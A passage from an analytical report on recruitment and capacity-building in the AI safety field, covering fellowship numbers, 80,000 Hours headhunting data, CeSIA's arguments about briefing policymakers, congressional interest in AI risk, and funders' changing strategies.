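According to 80,000 Hours, organisations that train fellows estimate that around 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with only around 300 for other kinds of work. One round of a policy fellowship run by the think tank IAPS drew thousands of applications, but when IAPS advertised a job helping to run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people. Press coverage of AI risk features many researchers, and readers are unlikely to learn from it that the field also needs people to run programmes.

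For autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field, and another on biosecurity. MATS says that over 80 per cent of its fellows stay on for six to twelve months after the ten-week programme, and that 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Some alumni therefore become founders without a special track. The cohort started on 28 September, so it is too early to tell whether the new track will produce more of them.

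A good founder could create jobs for some of the people programmes now turn away. But MATS might attract people who were about to start an organisation anyway. It could check this by tracking the founders it narrowly rejects.

Headhunting is the most direct route into a job, and 80,000 Hours has been unusually candid about its results. It stopped drawing up lists of candidates for employers in 2021, because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and started again in 2023. By mid-2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 hires where it had made some difference to the employer's search, or about one for every 20 searches. The real number may be higher, since employers don't always report back. In the last quarter of 2025 the team gave employers 647 "strong new leads", meaning people the employer hadn't known about before and went on to contact.

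Employers can therefore overlook good candidates even when the field is in the news. But in August 2026, 80,000 Hours disclosed that roughly half of the people eventually hired in its searches had never been in its database, even though its newsletter has over half a million subscribers. Some of these hires presumably found the field through other outreach, and some may have needed none.

In a survey of 91 employers, 45 gave usable answers about their best candidates, and about a fifth of those candidates had come from the organisation's job board. The board also sent employers more weak applicants than in 2024. As more people learn that these jobs exist, employers benefit less from having them listed and more from having the right person picked out.

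### Briefing policymakers

Officials who are briefed on AI risk rarely join the field. The briefings still matter for recruitment because officials create institutes and fund jobs, and because someone has to decide whether recruits should write research papers or talk to governments.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that the field has barely begun briefing policymakers. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He thinks at least a third of those he has met in international forums didn't know that serious people see a big problem. If he is right, public attention has replaced very little of what policymakers would learn from a briefing.

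The evidence is much weaker than the claim. The estimate is one person's impression from his meetings, and no one surveyed these policymakers. He runs an organisation that gives such briefings, which he calls "either a conflict of interest or two years of data", and he expects to drop some of his claims after further thought. He also wrote before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the alarm of September 2026 may have made his estimate out of date.

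CeSIA searched all 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one. "Superintelligence" appeared in 15, and "cyber" in 518. But the search matched exact words, so it missed submissions that described the danger in other terms. A commenter had an AI model read every submission and counted 108, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or a similar concern. The head of CeSIA accepted that his search had been too narrow. He then used a model to check 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had tagged as about AI pursuing its own goals, and found about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

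Even a perfect count couldn't measure how much policymakers know, because most of the submissions came from organisations trying to influence them. It also couldn't measure what those organisations believe. The post describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The groups named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign the submission. Organisations may therefore leave risks out of such documents more as a tactic than out of ignorance.

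There is better evidence that some politicians have taken an interest. Forty members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. According to the post, the number doubles every five and a half months, but it can't have grown that fast throughout, because starting from five members it would have exceeded the size of Congress by mid-2026. Members can also talk about loss of control without doing much about it, and he counts roughly three who push for safety even when it puts them at some disadvantage.

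Public events got officials' attention but didn't give them the argument for taking AI risk seriously. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities, ministers' staff became more interested in cyberattacks, but in his meetings their interest stopped there, and they asked whether it was "just hype". He agreed that the company was good at marketing but explained that the trend was real. Unlike a newspaper, an adviser with no stake in an AI company can answer an official's doubts in this way, though the official may reasonably wonder whether the adviser's wish to be invited back affects the advice.

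Officials are also hard to reach. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures quoted in the post. In Canada, one person working for the campaign group ControlAI got members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. This is encouraging, but we can't tell whether Canada would have held hearings without him.

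The post's author expects little from any single meeting. He cites research on canvassing in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that officials must hear the same thing repeatedly from independent sources. Ministers' advisers may not respond the way voters do. If he is right, though, press coverage and briefings make each other more believable, so public attention would raise the value of briefings.

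Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours light regulation, offered a different explanation for officials' lack of concern. After the AI summit in Delhi, he said that people in global policy circles have heard of AGI and dismiss it, partly because they see it as an American idea used to justify American power. An introductory briefing would add little for officials who have already heard the argument and distrust the people making it. They might still listen to an adviser from their own country.

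### Why organisations changed course

Funders and organisations have changed what they do since 2023, but rarely because they thought people now found the field on their own. When 80,000 Hours moved its main effort to AI in 2025, it said it was "taking a bet" that very capable AI could arrive soon, and admitted that the bet might not work out. It restarted headhunting partly for the same reason, since a hire has an effect sooner than a student does.

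80,000 Hours (2026) still works to inform people. Its May 2026 strategy is to explain why and how to work on AI risk and to help people into jobs. Early that year it had 17 staff on its podcast, videos and website, and 12 on advising, headhunting and the job board. It also sees an advantage in public worry, because people making the case for this work no longer start from scratch. This is the receptive case in the formula, where attention raises p1 as well as p0.

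Coefficient Giving still wants to fund introductory outreach, but increasingly for people whom student outreach misses. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* calls for videos and writing that reach new audiences, introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics, and programmes for mid-career people. It also calls for retreats where students can meet professionals. By May 2026 the funder was looking for people to start projects as well as waiting for applications, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

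All these organisations have an interest in the answer. A career-advice charity tends to find that people need career advice, and a funder of capacity-building has reason to think its money was well spent. Their decisions to cut back are more informative. The clearest example is 80,000 Hours' cut to its advertising, though the published reason was the quality of the people the ads attracted.

Some people in the field think early-stage recruitment of researchers should shrink regardless of how much the public knows about AI risk. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and said they would already give beginners less priority. One reply was that little of the field's impact comes from research, and that helping people understand the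 situation matters more. The commenter agreed that their argument applies much less to policy and communications, but thought that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors. Others answered that able recruits use the same AI tools to learn faster, and that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. On that timescale, the argument is a strong objection to courses for school pupils who hope to become researchers, but hardly an objection to recruiting a civil servant who could start next month.
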